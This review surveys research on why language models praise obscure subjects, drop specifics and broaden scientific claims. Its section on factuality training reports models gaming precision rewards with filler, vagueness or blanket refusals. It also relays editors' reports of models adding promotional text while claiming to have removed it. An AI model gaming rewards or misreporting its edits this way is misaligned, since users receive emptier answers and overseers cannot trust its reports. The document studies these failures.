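In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014) had people rate words from 24 collections of text in 10 languages, and positive words outnumbered negative ones. According to the abstract, reproduced in *Towards a science of human stories* (2017), the total was 100,000 words, and the bias hardly depends on how often people use a word. Since rare words are about as positive as common ones, a model that merely replaced rare words with common ones shouldn't become more flattering. This is a problem for the simplest form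 of the regression-to-the-mean hypothesis, although the participants rated single words and not phrases like "enduring legacy".

Wikipedia's articles are only slightly more positive than negative on average. *Sentiment Visualisation Widgets for Exploratory Search* (2016) used a dataset of 737,863 English articles, each scored separately from 1 to 5 for positivity and negativity. The averages were 2.17 for positivity and 1.92 for negativity, less than half a standard deviation apart. The dataset covers wars and disasters as well as people and towns, so biographies may well be more favorable. Still, a model that closely imitated Wikipedia would probably not produce much praise.

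### Do obscure subjects write their own descriptions?

If most of the text about obscure subjects is publicity that the subjects wrote or approved, a model could produce praise just by imitating it. Nobody seems to have counted how much of that text comes from the subjects themselves, but two studies of web pages make this conjecture plausible. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) found that most web domains belong to organizations, individuals and bloggers, while news sites, forums and encyclopedias are overrepresented among the largest domains. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) compared a crawl of British websites with pages that Reddit users had upvoted at least three times, and found considerably more promotional text in the crawl. Obscure subjects probably appear mostly on the smaller, less popular sites, but neither study checked this.

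Some promoters now target AI systems directly. *GEOHunter* (2026) mapped a network of accounts on Chinese platforms that publish promotional articles about clients to influence AI search. Articles like these could affect a model that searches the web today, but they can't explain the Douéra passage from 2023.

Self-promotion also can't explain praise for subjects that have no publicist. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing quotes a passage claiming that *Nototrichium divaricatum*, a Hawaiian plant, "contributes to Hawaii's rich cultural heritage". The editors also note that models overuse the same promotional phrases whatever the topic. A model that copied each subject's own publicity should use different phrases for a restaurant than for a shrub.

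Comparing different kinds of subjects would be a good way to test whether self-promotion causes the flattery. If it does, praise should increase with obscurity for companies, resorts and musicians, but much less for beetles and rivers.

### Do judges reward a positive tone?

AI judges often stand in for human raters. If these judges choose positive text more often, an assistant trained on their choices could learn to write it.

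The first large test, in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), found nearly the opposite. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote answers to mathematics and science questions in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone while keeping their conclusions. Six AI judges then chose between a better and a worse answer. The judges avoided emotional answers, so they were generally less accurate when the better answer was emotional and more accurate when the worse one was. The cheerful tone did the least damage and the fearful tone the most.

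Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated the test with newer judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Judges sometimes change their minds when they see the same question twice, so the researchers subtracted those changes:

effect of tone = share of verdicts changed by the rewrite − share changed by simple repetition

The effect of tone was 29 to 38 verdicts per 100 for the five judges from 2026 and 30 for GPT-4o, from 2024, so newer judges are no less sensitive to tone. When the better answer was the emotional one, its share of verdicts fell by 55 to 77 percentage points. An emotional tone on the worse answer made little difference, but the judges rarely chose that answer even without it.

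These figures combine all four tones, and some of the rewrites were unpleasant. One angry answer includes the line "Do I have to spell it out for you?" A judge has good reason to mark that down. Lukassen and colleagues also warn that the rewriting may have made answers less clear, which would lower their quality as well as change their tone.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, found some movement toward emotional answers. They started with pairs in which people had preferred one answer, then had Gemini-2.0-Flash remove emotional language from the better answer and add it to the worse one. Their measure was

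bias sensitivity = originally correct verdicts that became wrong / originally correct verdicts

Tone flipped 3.0% to 51.4% of correct verdicts from judges that write out their verdicts, and 4.7% to 14.9% of those from reward models. Attractive formatting flipped 20.4% to 50.2% of the reward models' correct verdicts, so tone had a fairly minor influence on them by comparison.

The measure counts only the verdicts that went wrong and doesn't subtract random changes, so the lowest figures may be mostly noise. The weaker judges do seem to favor emotional text, but the evidence from stronger ones suggests the opposite.

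None of these experiments tested praise of a subject. "A pivotal figure with an enduring legacy" is flattering but calm in tone, so a judge that gives cheerful answers low scores might still score this one well. The reward-model study by Bharadwaj and colleagues doesn't settle this either, since it tested agreement with the user. A direct test could have both people and models judge pairs of biographies that differ only in their promotional adjectives.

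### Does the request invite advocacy?

Wikipedia can delete an article if its subject lacks coverage in independent sources, so a request for a Wikipedia article about an obscure subject is in effect a request for evidence that the subject deserves one. Wikipedia editors report that models often respond by listing the outlets that have covered the subject, and that they echo phrases from Wikipedia's rules, such as "independent coverage".

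One addition about an Adelaide pancake restaurant mentions news reports of incidents in the surrounding area, "underscoring its role as a well-known late-night venue". The reference for this sentence didn't exist. A draft about an Iranian runner has a whole section listing media coverage.

*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) found that petitions, a more open form of advocacy, became modestly more positive after the platform added an AI writing tool. Together with Huber and Niklaus's mixed results, this suggests that tone depends on the task.

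But models also praise subjects whose importance nobody disputes. In text added to the article on Kumba, a city in Cameroon, new roads "helped solidify its role as a regional hub". The editors say that the output tends to sound like advertising even when the prompt asks for an encyclopedic tone, and that models often insert promotional language while claiming to have removed it.

### What happens when a model gets the neutrality rules?

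If the request were the main cause, explicit rules should help. Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing Like an AI* with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Medium, which are now mostly of historical interest. They used edits that Wikipedia's editors made from 2004 to 2019 to remove biased language. Each model had to label 300 passages, half from before such an edit and half from after, as biased or neutral.

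Some of the researchers' prompts contained only a minimal definition of neutrality, while others included Wikipedia's policy or ten labeled examples. The best accuracy was 64%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the different prompts made no significant difference. GPT-3.5 called too many passages biased and Mistral-Medium called too many neutral. The models seemed to rely on simple cues such as highly subjective adjectives, an approach that would miss praise in plainer words.

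GPT-4 did better at rewriting biased passages to make them neutral, removing 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed. It also made many other changes and added more words than it removed, while the editors removed more than they added. Crowdworkers rated the AI versions more neutral than the editors' 70% of the time and more fluent 61% of the time.

Even GPT-4 could remove much of the biased language from passages it was given to fix, so its promotional writing can't come from a complete inability to write neutrally. The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4 would have avoided praise in a new article, and the corpus includes kinds of bias other than flattery.

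### Tracing a stock phrase to its source

Researchers could look for the origin of promotional phrases in the training data, as Hamilton and Mimno (2026) did for a cliché in fiction in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* They collected 20,000 stories by asking four models for a story with no further instructions. At least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "clockmaker" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and over half had a lighthouse.

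They then counted these words in possible sources, including the public training data of the open model OLMo 3. "Elias" appeared 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories, compared with 2.7 in published novels and 52.7 in the stories from OLMo 3's post-training data. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contained any of the 11 words. The share of stories with at least one of the words rose from 3.0% in the fine-tuning data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

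*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) overstates this result by calling it an "end-to-end attribution" of the pattern to its source documents. Hamilton and Mimno located the words, but they concluded that frequency alone couldn't explain why the words dominate. They suspect that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving the harmless lighthouse stories, but they didn't test this or retrain a model without the 3,053 stories.

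Researchers could use the same method to trace phrases like "enduring legacy". They could have an open model describe obscure subjects, find the phrases it uses far more often than human writers do, and count them in the data from each stage of training. If favorable source text is the cause, the phrases should already be common in pretraining pages about similar subjects. If self-promotion is the cause, they should be concentrated on the subjects' own websites. If raters or judges are the cause, the phrases should appear more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones. Hamilton and Mimno counted lighthouses only in the preferred answers, so their figures can't show whether raters or judges favored them.

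### Subtler praise in newer models

Wikipedia's editors write that older models such as GPT-4 tend to be blatantly positive, while newer ones are more likely to be "subtly positive". They also say that lists of media coverage are more common in text from tools released in 2025 or later. A list of newspapers contains hardly any positive words, so the sentiment analysis tool VADER would score it as neutral, even though the list is meant to make the subject look important.

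There seem to be no published measurements of praise in descriptions written by 2026 models. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026), which compares Wikipedia with xAI's AI-generated encyclopedia, uses a model to check whether a passage praises, admires or glorifies someone or something. This kind of check could catch praise that a word list misses.

Lists of forbidden phrases may make praise harder to find. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned the most overused character names, models overused other names instead. If developers ban "vibrant" and "groundbreaking", models may praise their subjects just as much in words that nobody is tracking yet.

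## Does the pattern persist when the facts are in front of the model?

Open-book tasks help to separate the proposed causes because the prompt contains the source text, so the model doesn't need to know the facts already. If it still leaves out specifics, their rarity in the training data can't be the whole explanation, and decoding or preference training becomes a more likely cause.

A fact missing from a model's summary is weak evidence of the pattern by itself, because every summary leaves something out. Researchers need to compare the summary with a human summary of the same text, or use a task such as paraphrasing, which should keep every fact.

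### Broader conclusions in summaries of research

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from 10 models, including versions of GPT, LLaMA, Claude and DeepSeek. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and 600 were summaries of full-length medical articles. A text counted as having a broad conclusion if it did any of three things:

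- It made a claim about a whole category instead of the people studied, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It stated a result in the present tense. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee did not cause significantly more premature heartbeats among the participants. ChatGPT turned this into a claim that coffee does not significantly increase them.
- It recommended an action. One abstract gave results in support of the Mediterranean diet for heart patients, and Claude wrote that the diet "should be considered".

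Two researchers labelled the texts. A third, who didn't know which texts came from models, labelled 100 of them and mostly agreed (kappa 0.79 to 0.95).

One example comes close to the pattern Wikipedia's editors describe. An abstract on the diabetes drug dulaglutide specified two weekly doses, a 26-week comparison with a placebo, and no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. That sentence omits all of these details, and its praise could apply to hundreds of drugs.

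The study didn't count changes like these, though. A summary that kept every dose and date would still be classified as broad if it switched to the present tense. So the results show how often models removed the limits on a claim, which is only one way to lose specifics.

With all models combined, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the abstracts, but the models differed greatly. The table shows the share of texts with a broad conclusion for 100 medical abstracts, using either a plain request for a summary or one with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

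| Text | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

The Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, but this doesn't rule out a real difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's share was 40%, twice that of the abstracts, and a larger sample might have made the difference significant.

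Random mistakes can't explain the results, because models rarely made a broad conclusion narrower. LLaMA 3.3 broadened the conclusions of 71 abstracts and narrowed those of two.

The request for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely for every model in the table except Claude. Overall, it raised the odds of one by a factor of 1.90. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to how people tend to think of a pink elephant when told not to, but they didn't test that explanation. Telling the models to work step by step made no significant difference.

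To compare the models with people, the researchers used 100 medical articles that experts had summarized for NEJM Journal Watch, a publication for doctors. The experts' summaries were about as cautious as the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

Both the paper and Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* misleadingly describe this as about five times more likely. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 40% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models' share at 76%, less than twice as high. Journal Watch's contributors are also unusually careful writers, and a university press office might have done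 no better than the models.

The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, so a share of 60% at 0.7 would fall to about 26%. In the earlier toy model of an obscure engineer, by contrast, a low temperature made generic phrases more common. This may be because the most likely next words are often the source's own when the source is in the prompt, and copying them keeps its past tense and the limits on its claims. However, only 400 of the summaries used temperature 0.

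The reason models broaden claims is unclear. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that human raters reward confident, widely applicable answers. *Generics in science communication* (2026) offers a related explanation, that models rate such claims as more credible than people do. In its survey, models gave scientific conclusions, including generic ones, higher ratings than laypeople or experts did. If models like these serve as judges in post-training, they could reward broad claims even when human raters wouldn't.

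### Do newer models do the same?

All ten of those models are now old, and no one seems to have repeated the test exactly with 2026 models. The closest study, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models keep a source's level of certainty. Five models received 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, one sentence at a time. They either paraphrased each sentence or rewrote it for newspaper readers or patients. GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether the original or the rewrite expressed more certainty, without being told which was which. People often disagree about this, but GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts matched the average human judgment better than a typical individual's did.

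Even in plain paraphrases of scientific findings, 37.5% to 64% of the outputs expressed a different level of certainty from the original. Most models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one case, a radiology report gave chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone, and Qwen3 8B's output presented the disease as the cause.

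Larger models also changed the certainty of findings, but not always in the same direction. In newspaper rewrites, Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the certainty of 49.9% of the findings and lowered it for about 20%, while GPT-5.4 raised it for 15.1% and lowered it for 31%. Journalists changed the certainty of 23.9% of the same findings, although they may have had other information about the research.

Models changed the certainty of 12.5% to 38.3% of the outputs for radiology sentences, compared with 37.5% to 75.3% for scientific findings. This suggests that unfamiliar content didn't cause the changes, because the radiology sentences describe individual patients and should have been the least familiar. Belem and colleagues suggest that models replace the wording of scientific claims with familiar phrases from pretraining, and have fewer such phrases for a particular patient. They also found no meaningful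 correlation between whether a model already agreed with a claim and whether it strengthened that claim.

The radiology errors did accumulate, however. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences more certain after one paraphrase, and 40% after paraphrasing its own output four more times.

The results on prompts and temperature differ from those of Peters and Chin-Yee. Instructions to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original certainty reduced the changes in newspaper rewrites from 64.3% to 41.9%. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) made changes more common, and most of the additional changes made claims sound more certain. The two studies measure different things, since a model can keep a source's past tense and still delete a "may", but together they rule out a low temperature as a general remedy.

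Omitting a qualifier such as "may" is different from omitting a name or date. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) looked at information more broadly. It compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on material ranging from Chinese fiction to European law. On a scale from 1 to 5, raters scored the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but they found the GPT and Claude summaries slightly more coherent than the human ones.

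The human summaries were also shorter relative to their sources, so people didn't include more information just by writing more. The models' noun phrases had fewer modifiers, which often give specifics, as "train-coupling" does in "train-coupling device". However, Liu and colleagues counted all modifiers, including empty ones such as "remarkable", and didn't check which facts the summaries left out.

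Some evidence points the other way. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 on summarizing a clinical consensus about knee rehabilitation in 300 words or fewer. But the study covered only one consensus, and the researchers generated each summary only once, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

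### The same task for famous and obscure subjects

Unlike these studies, *TailNLG* compared famous subjects with obscure ones. It gave six small open models facts from Wikidata, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Jet Li, place of birth, Beijing". The models turned the facts into short descriptions in English, Italian or Spanish. The researchers then compared these with reference descriptions that people had written or that software had translated from human-written ones.

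They used several measures. BERTScore uses a language model to estimate how close two texts are in meaning. Overlap scores count the words or characters that the texts share. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to the model, and the researchers treat it as a sign of uncertainty. These are the English results for the larger model of each family:

| Model | BERTScore, obscure | BERTScore, well known | Perplexity, obscure | Perplexity, well known |
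|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.61 | 0.65 | 93 | 59 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 134 | 98 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.63 | 0.66 | 330 | 397 |

BERTScores were higher for the well-known subjects, but overlap scores for the two groups were nearly equal in English. In Italian, Llama and Gemma had significantly higher overlap for the obscure subjects. Perplexity was higher for obscure subjects in Llama and Qwen but lower in Gemma.

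The measures disagree partly because adding words to a description reduces its overlap with the reference, even if the meaning stays close. The researchers suspect that the model added words more often when describing famous subjects. In their example, the input about Karl Marx gave only his wife's name and his statelessness, but the model's Italian description added that he was apathetic toward citizenship and preferred to remain stateless. If models often do this, they embellish famous people more than obscure ones, at least when the facts are in the prompt.

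BERTScore may compare texts about famous names more reliably, because the language model behind it has probably seen those names more often. High perplexity may only mean that a name is unusual. When the researchers measured the names by themselves, the obscure ones were less predictable.

*TailNLG* is therefore weak evidence that models describe obscure subjects worse than well-known ones even when they have the facts, and it doesn't measure praise. But its data would suit a much better test. Each input lists every fact the description should contain, so researchers could count how many the model left out.

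### Do summaries add praise?

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether summaries change the sentiment of their sources. Four older models summarized 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini then classified each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative.

For the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. It affected 6.2% to 7.4% of all reviews with three of the models and 21.2% with Phi-3-mini. Only 1.6% to 2.6% went from neutral to positive.

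These figures partly reflect how many reviews of each kind there were. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 reviews were positive and 100 were neutral. If 7% of all reviews went from positive to neutral, that would be one in ten of the positive reviews. If 2% went from neutral to positive, that would be one in five of the neutral reviews. A neutral review could therefore be more likely to become positive than a positive review to become neutral.

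The total share of positive texts avoids this problem. It fell with every model, by about 3 to 4 percentage points for three of them and 19 for Phi-3-mini. The news interviews mostly shifted from neutral to negative or the reverse. Overall, these models didn't make their sources more flattering.

In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 political news articles from the summarizers built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. Of the negative articles, 34.8% received a less negative summary, while 8.8% of the other articles received a negative one.

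The program that measured negativity had only two categories, negative and not negative, so it couldn't tell neutral summaries from flattering ones. The results on political parties are more useful because they include favorable coverage. The summarizers toned down 34.9% of the articles that favored the Democrats and 41.2% of those that favored the Republicans. When an article was neutral toward a party, the summary stayed neutral more than 95% of the time.

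Some of this shift may come from labelling errors. GPT-5.2, which labelled the stances, agreed with people on 92% of the texts for Democrats and 82% for Republicans. If it wrongly labelled a neutral article as favourable, it would probably label the summary correctly, and the summarizer would seem to have removed praise that the article never contained. This is regression to the mean in the statistical sense. Mislabelling favourable articles as neutral would likewise make summarizers seem to add praise, but the study found very little of that.

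The browsers did add other material. On average, 14.7% of the sentences in a summary contained something that the article neither confirmed nor contradicted. When Xia and colleagues examined 90 summaries closely, they traced most of the inaccuracies to loose wording and extra background information. For 78.0% of the most engaging articles, the summary was less engaging than the original, so a summary can evidently lose vividness without becoming flattering.

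Other summaries do add a slant, but not necessarily a favourable one. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) studied one-sentence summaries that 27 older systems wrote of BBC articles. They looked for framing, such as evaluative wording or selective emphasis that steers the reader toward one interpretation. Summaries by large models such as GPT-4 often contained more framing than the human-written ones.

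In their example, the human summary reports that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been found in South African burgers and sausages. The model instead wrote of "a growing scandal" over "meat products that contain animals", replacing the three animals with a phrase that fits any meat product. This closely resembles the train-coupling example from Wikipedia's guide, except that the added judgment is negative.

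There is good evidence that models drop qualifications from claims when the source is in the prompt, but much less evidence that they add praise. The move toward neutral language differs from the change that Wikipedia's editors describe, because it makes favourable text less flattering and softens critical text without adding compliments.

The source may prevent the praise by giving the model a tone to follow. But the type of writing may also matter, because these studies mostly used news, reviews and research, while the editors' examples come from encyclopedia articles, often about obscure subjects. To test both explanations, researchers could ask a model for encyclopedia articles about the same obscure people twice, once from memory and once with a dry, factual source. If the praise appeared only in the articles written from memory, the lack of a source would be the likely cause. If it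 appeared in both, the request for an encyclopedia article would be a more likely cause.

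## Does training for accuracy make descriptions emptier?

Developers can reduce invented facts by training a model to maximize factual precision. But a model can also raise its precision by writing less or by keeping to generalities, so this training may remove true facts along with false ones. How many true facts are lost depends heavily on what else the reward measures.

### Why general claims are safest

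If each claim a model makes has a 95% chance of being true and errors are independent, an answer with fifty claims has only about an 8% chance of containing no false ones. Rewarding precision therefore encourages models to make fewer claims, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe as a shortcut that models find during training.

Average precision also favors short answers, because a model is surer of some facts than of others. Suppose a model is 99% sure that the fictional Tobias Hennock was an engineer, 90% sure that he was English, 60% sure that he designed a railway coupling, and 30% sure that he patented it in 1872.

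| Claims in the answer | Expected precision | Expected correct claims |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 99% | 1.0 |
| Engineer, English | 94.5% | 1.9 |
| Engineer, English, coupling | 83% | 2.5 |
| Engineer, English, coupling, 1872 | 70% | 2.8 |

Precision is highest when the answer contains nothing distinctive about Hennock.

A model can also raise its precision without dropping a claim, by making the claim less specific. Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025), in *InFact*, compare the statements that Barack Obama was born in the United States and that he was born in Honolulu. Both are true, but the second is more informative. Since everyone born in Honolulu was born in the United States,

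P(born in the United States) ≥ P(born in Honolulu)

whoever the person is and whatever the model knows. A score like VeriScore counts either statement as one claim, so on average the vaguer version never lowers precision and often raises it.

Chen and colleagues found that a model's answers lost detail when they selected its training answers for precision alone. They had a small Llama model write ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions, then fine-tuned it on the most precise answer to each. Its average precision on six tests rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes a faster decline during reinforcement learning. When the reward covered only accuracy, one model's answers became much shorter within a few training steps.

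### Immigration law instead of Leon Wildes

Rewarding the number of correct claims as well as accuracy may not make descriptions more informative, because a model can increase that number with facts about something else. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that "specific details about his work are not readily available". It then gave many correct facts about immigration law. In his most famous case, Wildes defended John Lennon against deportation in the 1970s.

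The answer had high precision and plenty of detail, but almost none of it was about Wildes. Most of the text would suit any immigration lawyer, which is close to the substitution that Wikipedia's editors describe. However, the filler was neutral, and the answer included a statement that the model lacked details.

Chen and colleagues therefore added a term for relevance:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × ln(1 + F) + μ × B

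F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. B is 1 if a judge model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance matter, and the logarithm makes each extra fact worth less than the one before. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

During training, the model wrote four answers to each question. To score them all in time, the researchers had to speed up VeriScore from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds.

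They tried several versions of the reward. The table gives averages over the six tests. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
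| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised precision by 24.7 percentage points, but the judge preferred the original model's answers more often than not. Adding the detail term to the reward improved both precision and the number of supported claims, yet the win rate fell further. Chen and colleagues examined the answers and found that the model had added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Measuring precision and detail level together can therefore fail to reveal that answers have become less relevant.

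Surprisingly, the model trained only for precision didn't write fewer correct claims than the original. The "+ 1" in the formula may be part of the reason. Chen and colleagues included it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also discourages very short answers, since one correct claim earns 0.50 while fifty earn 0.98.

The detail bonus, however, was tiny. With λ at 0.01, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, much less than a single error typically subtracts. Some of the difference between the runs with and without the bonus may therefore be due to chance.

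The relevance term prevented most of the damage. On the 183 biographies from FActScore, the version trained for both precision and relevance raised precision from 25.9% to 47.1% and the number of supported claims from 10.3 to 14.8. It also beat the original model in 59.8% of comparisons. So training for accuracy needn't reduce the number of correct facts, at least for this small model. However, the biography results combine famous and obscure people, and a judge's preference doesn't measure how many distinctive facts a biography contains. AI judges also sometimes prefer vague answers that people reject, as the experiments on reward models showed.

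### An attempt to reproduce the results

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods of training for accuracy, including Chen and colleagues' method. For that method, they used only a tenth of the original training steps and adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. On biographies, precision rose slightly, from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. Since the reward hardly changed during training, these results are weak evidence of what the full training would do.

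They also analyzed the reward, using a language model to identify filler claims, which are true but don't address the prompt. They found filler in 36% of the biographies from this method, and biographies with more of it tended to earn higher rewards. The reward's relevance term did too little to offset this, because the precision term had a much larger effect on the total.

This doesn't show that the training caused the filler. Filtering out irrelevant claims removed 1.4 supported claims per biography from the original model's answers and 1.1 from the trained model's. Other trained models that wrote long answers had filler in up to 46% of their biographies. The filter was also unreliable. Two of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with only 55% of its decisions to remove a claim.

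Two of the other methods show how a model can score well by giving almost no information. FAITH, a method built around short questions, produced biographies with an average of 0.4 supported claims. It still had the highest precision in the comparison, at 37.4%, while the untrained model had 35.1%.

KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, answering is worth more than declining only when

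2p − (1 − p) > 1

which means that p must be above two-thirds. A model will rarely be that sure of an obscure fact. In several of Amatya and colleagues' runs, the model learned to refuse almost everything, although the original two-stage procedure avoided this.

### Rewarding facts that the model already knows

Another approach is to specify which facts a good answer should contain. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, build a checklist of facts for each question from the original model's answers. The model answers the question eight times, and a program checks the claims against Wikipedia. The checklist consists of the supported claims, with duplicates and unimportant items removed.

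The trained model then earns a reward for stating checklist facts:

recall reward = facts stated correctly / (facts stated correctly + facts contradicted + facts missing)

A second term penalizes contradictions, and a separate small model estimates whether each claim in the answer is true. Smaller rewards cover length, format and general quality.

The researchers tested different reward weights with Qwen2.5-14B. When the only factual reward was the estimate of truth, precision on questions from Wikipedia articles rose from 43.5% to 72.4%, but the number of supported claims per answer, counting at most 32, fell from about 21 to 12. With the checklist included, precision rose to 55.2% and the number of supported claims was about 22. On a different test, a judge preferred the checklist version to the original in 94.6% of comparisons, but preferred the truth-only version to the original in 36.8%.

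The original model was a weak baseline because it was a pretrained model given ten examples, not a finished assistant. The comparison between the two trained versions is therefore better evidence than the 94.6% figure.

A checklist should work well for facts that a model has stored but seldom mentions, because a fact needs to appear in only one of the eight answers. If one answer mentioned Hennock's coupling, later answers would lose reward for leaving it out. But the checklist can't include facts that the model never produces or Wikipedia lacks, and removing unimportant items might delete an odd but distinctive detail. The main results don't separate famous subjects from obscure ones.

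Rewarding coverage too strongly causes the opposite problem. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied rewards based on lists of what an answer should contain. Models trained this way wrote fuller answers, but the answers were also wordier and had more unnecessary or incorrect material. On one medical test, they beat the untrained model's answers only 10.6% of the time. When the researchers also required each part of an answer to be necessary and correct, the win rate rose to 68.0%, with about the same coverage.

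When the prompt includes source documents, a model can also take the shortcut of copying them. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that rewards for faithfulness led models to do this. This failure differs from the one in the Wildes answer because copying preserves the specifics.

### Removing claims the model doubts

Other methods train a model to leave out claims when its confidence in them is low. This removes errors, but confidence is often lowest for the details that distinguish an obscure person.

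*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) gives the clearest example. The researchers had models write biographies and split them into claims. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict which claims were true. They deleted the other claims and fine-tuned each model on what remained.

Mistral-7B's precision rose from 29.6% to 76.6%. Total claims per biography fell from 63.1 to 10.5, and refusals rose from 1.2% to 29.3%. Multiplying precision by total claims suggests that supported claims per biography fell from about 19 to 8, even without counting the refusals.

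Much of the improvement seems to have come from writing less. Fine-tuning on a random selection of the claims, without removing false ones, already raised precision to 53.4%. The researchers shortened all the training texts to the same number of claims to compare the filters fairly. A developer could therefore use the same probe and keep more detail.

The probe also seems to have favored vaguer claims. The researchers compared it with a filter that checked each claim against a Wikipedia article. Claims that only the probe accepted were generally shorter and less detailed than those that only the filter accepted. This is direct evidence that selecting claims that a model represents as true can reduce their specificity as well as their number.

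The study reports results by rarity, measured by how often each name appears in a large collection of web text. For Mistral's biographies, the probe's advantage over the Wikipedia filter in precision was 19 percentage points for the least-mentioned quarter of people and 6.5 points for the most-mentioned quarter. Llama-2 and Gemma showed the same pattern. The probe therefore improved precision most for obscure people, but the comparison doesn't show how many facts about them were left.

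*Only Say What You Know* applies a similar idea to reasoning models. As it reasons, the model labels each step reliable or unreliable, and it bases its final answer on the reliable ones. To make training examples, the researchers checked the claims in each step with VeriScore and had GPT-5 delete or tone down anything that came from an unreliable step.

The new method raised Qwen3-14B's score on VeriScore's combined measure of precision and detail from 43.5 to 54.7 on biographies. Training the model to refuse when unsure lowered the score to 32.2. But the new method also made answers about 61% shorter across the tests. Some true facts were probably lost, because each label covers a whole step, and an unreliable step can contain correct claims. Toning down a doubtful claim can also replace a specific detail with a general statement.

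Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, let the user choose how cautious the model should be. They prompt the model for a biography containing only information it is, for example, 90% confident about. Prompting alone didn't work with Mistral-7B, so they made training examples by removing the lowest-confidence claims from a biography until the rest reached the requested precision.

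| Requested precision | Biographies that reached it, prompt only | Biographies that reached it, after training |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 23.6% |

Oddly, the strictest request succeeded most often, probably because it produces very short biographies, in which perfect precision is easier to achieve. A fully correct biography also meets the 90% target, so users who want 90% precision would do better to ask for 100%.

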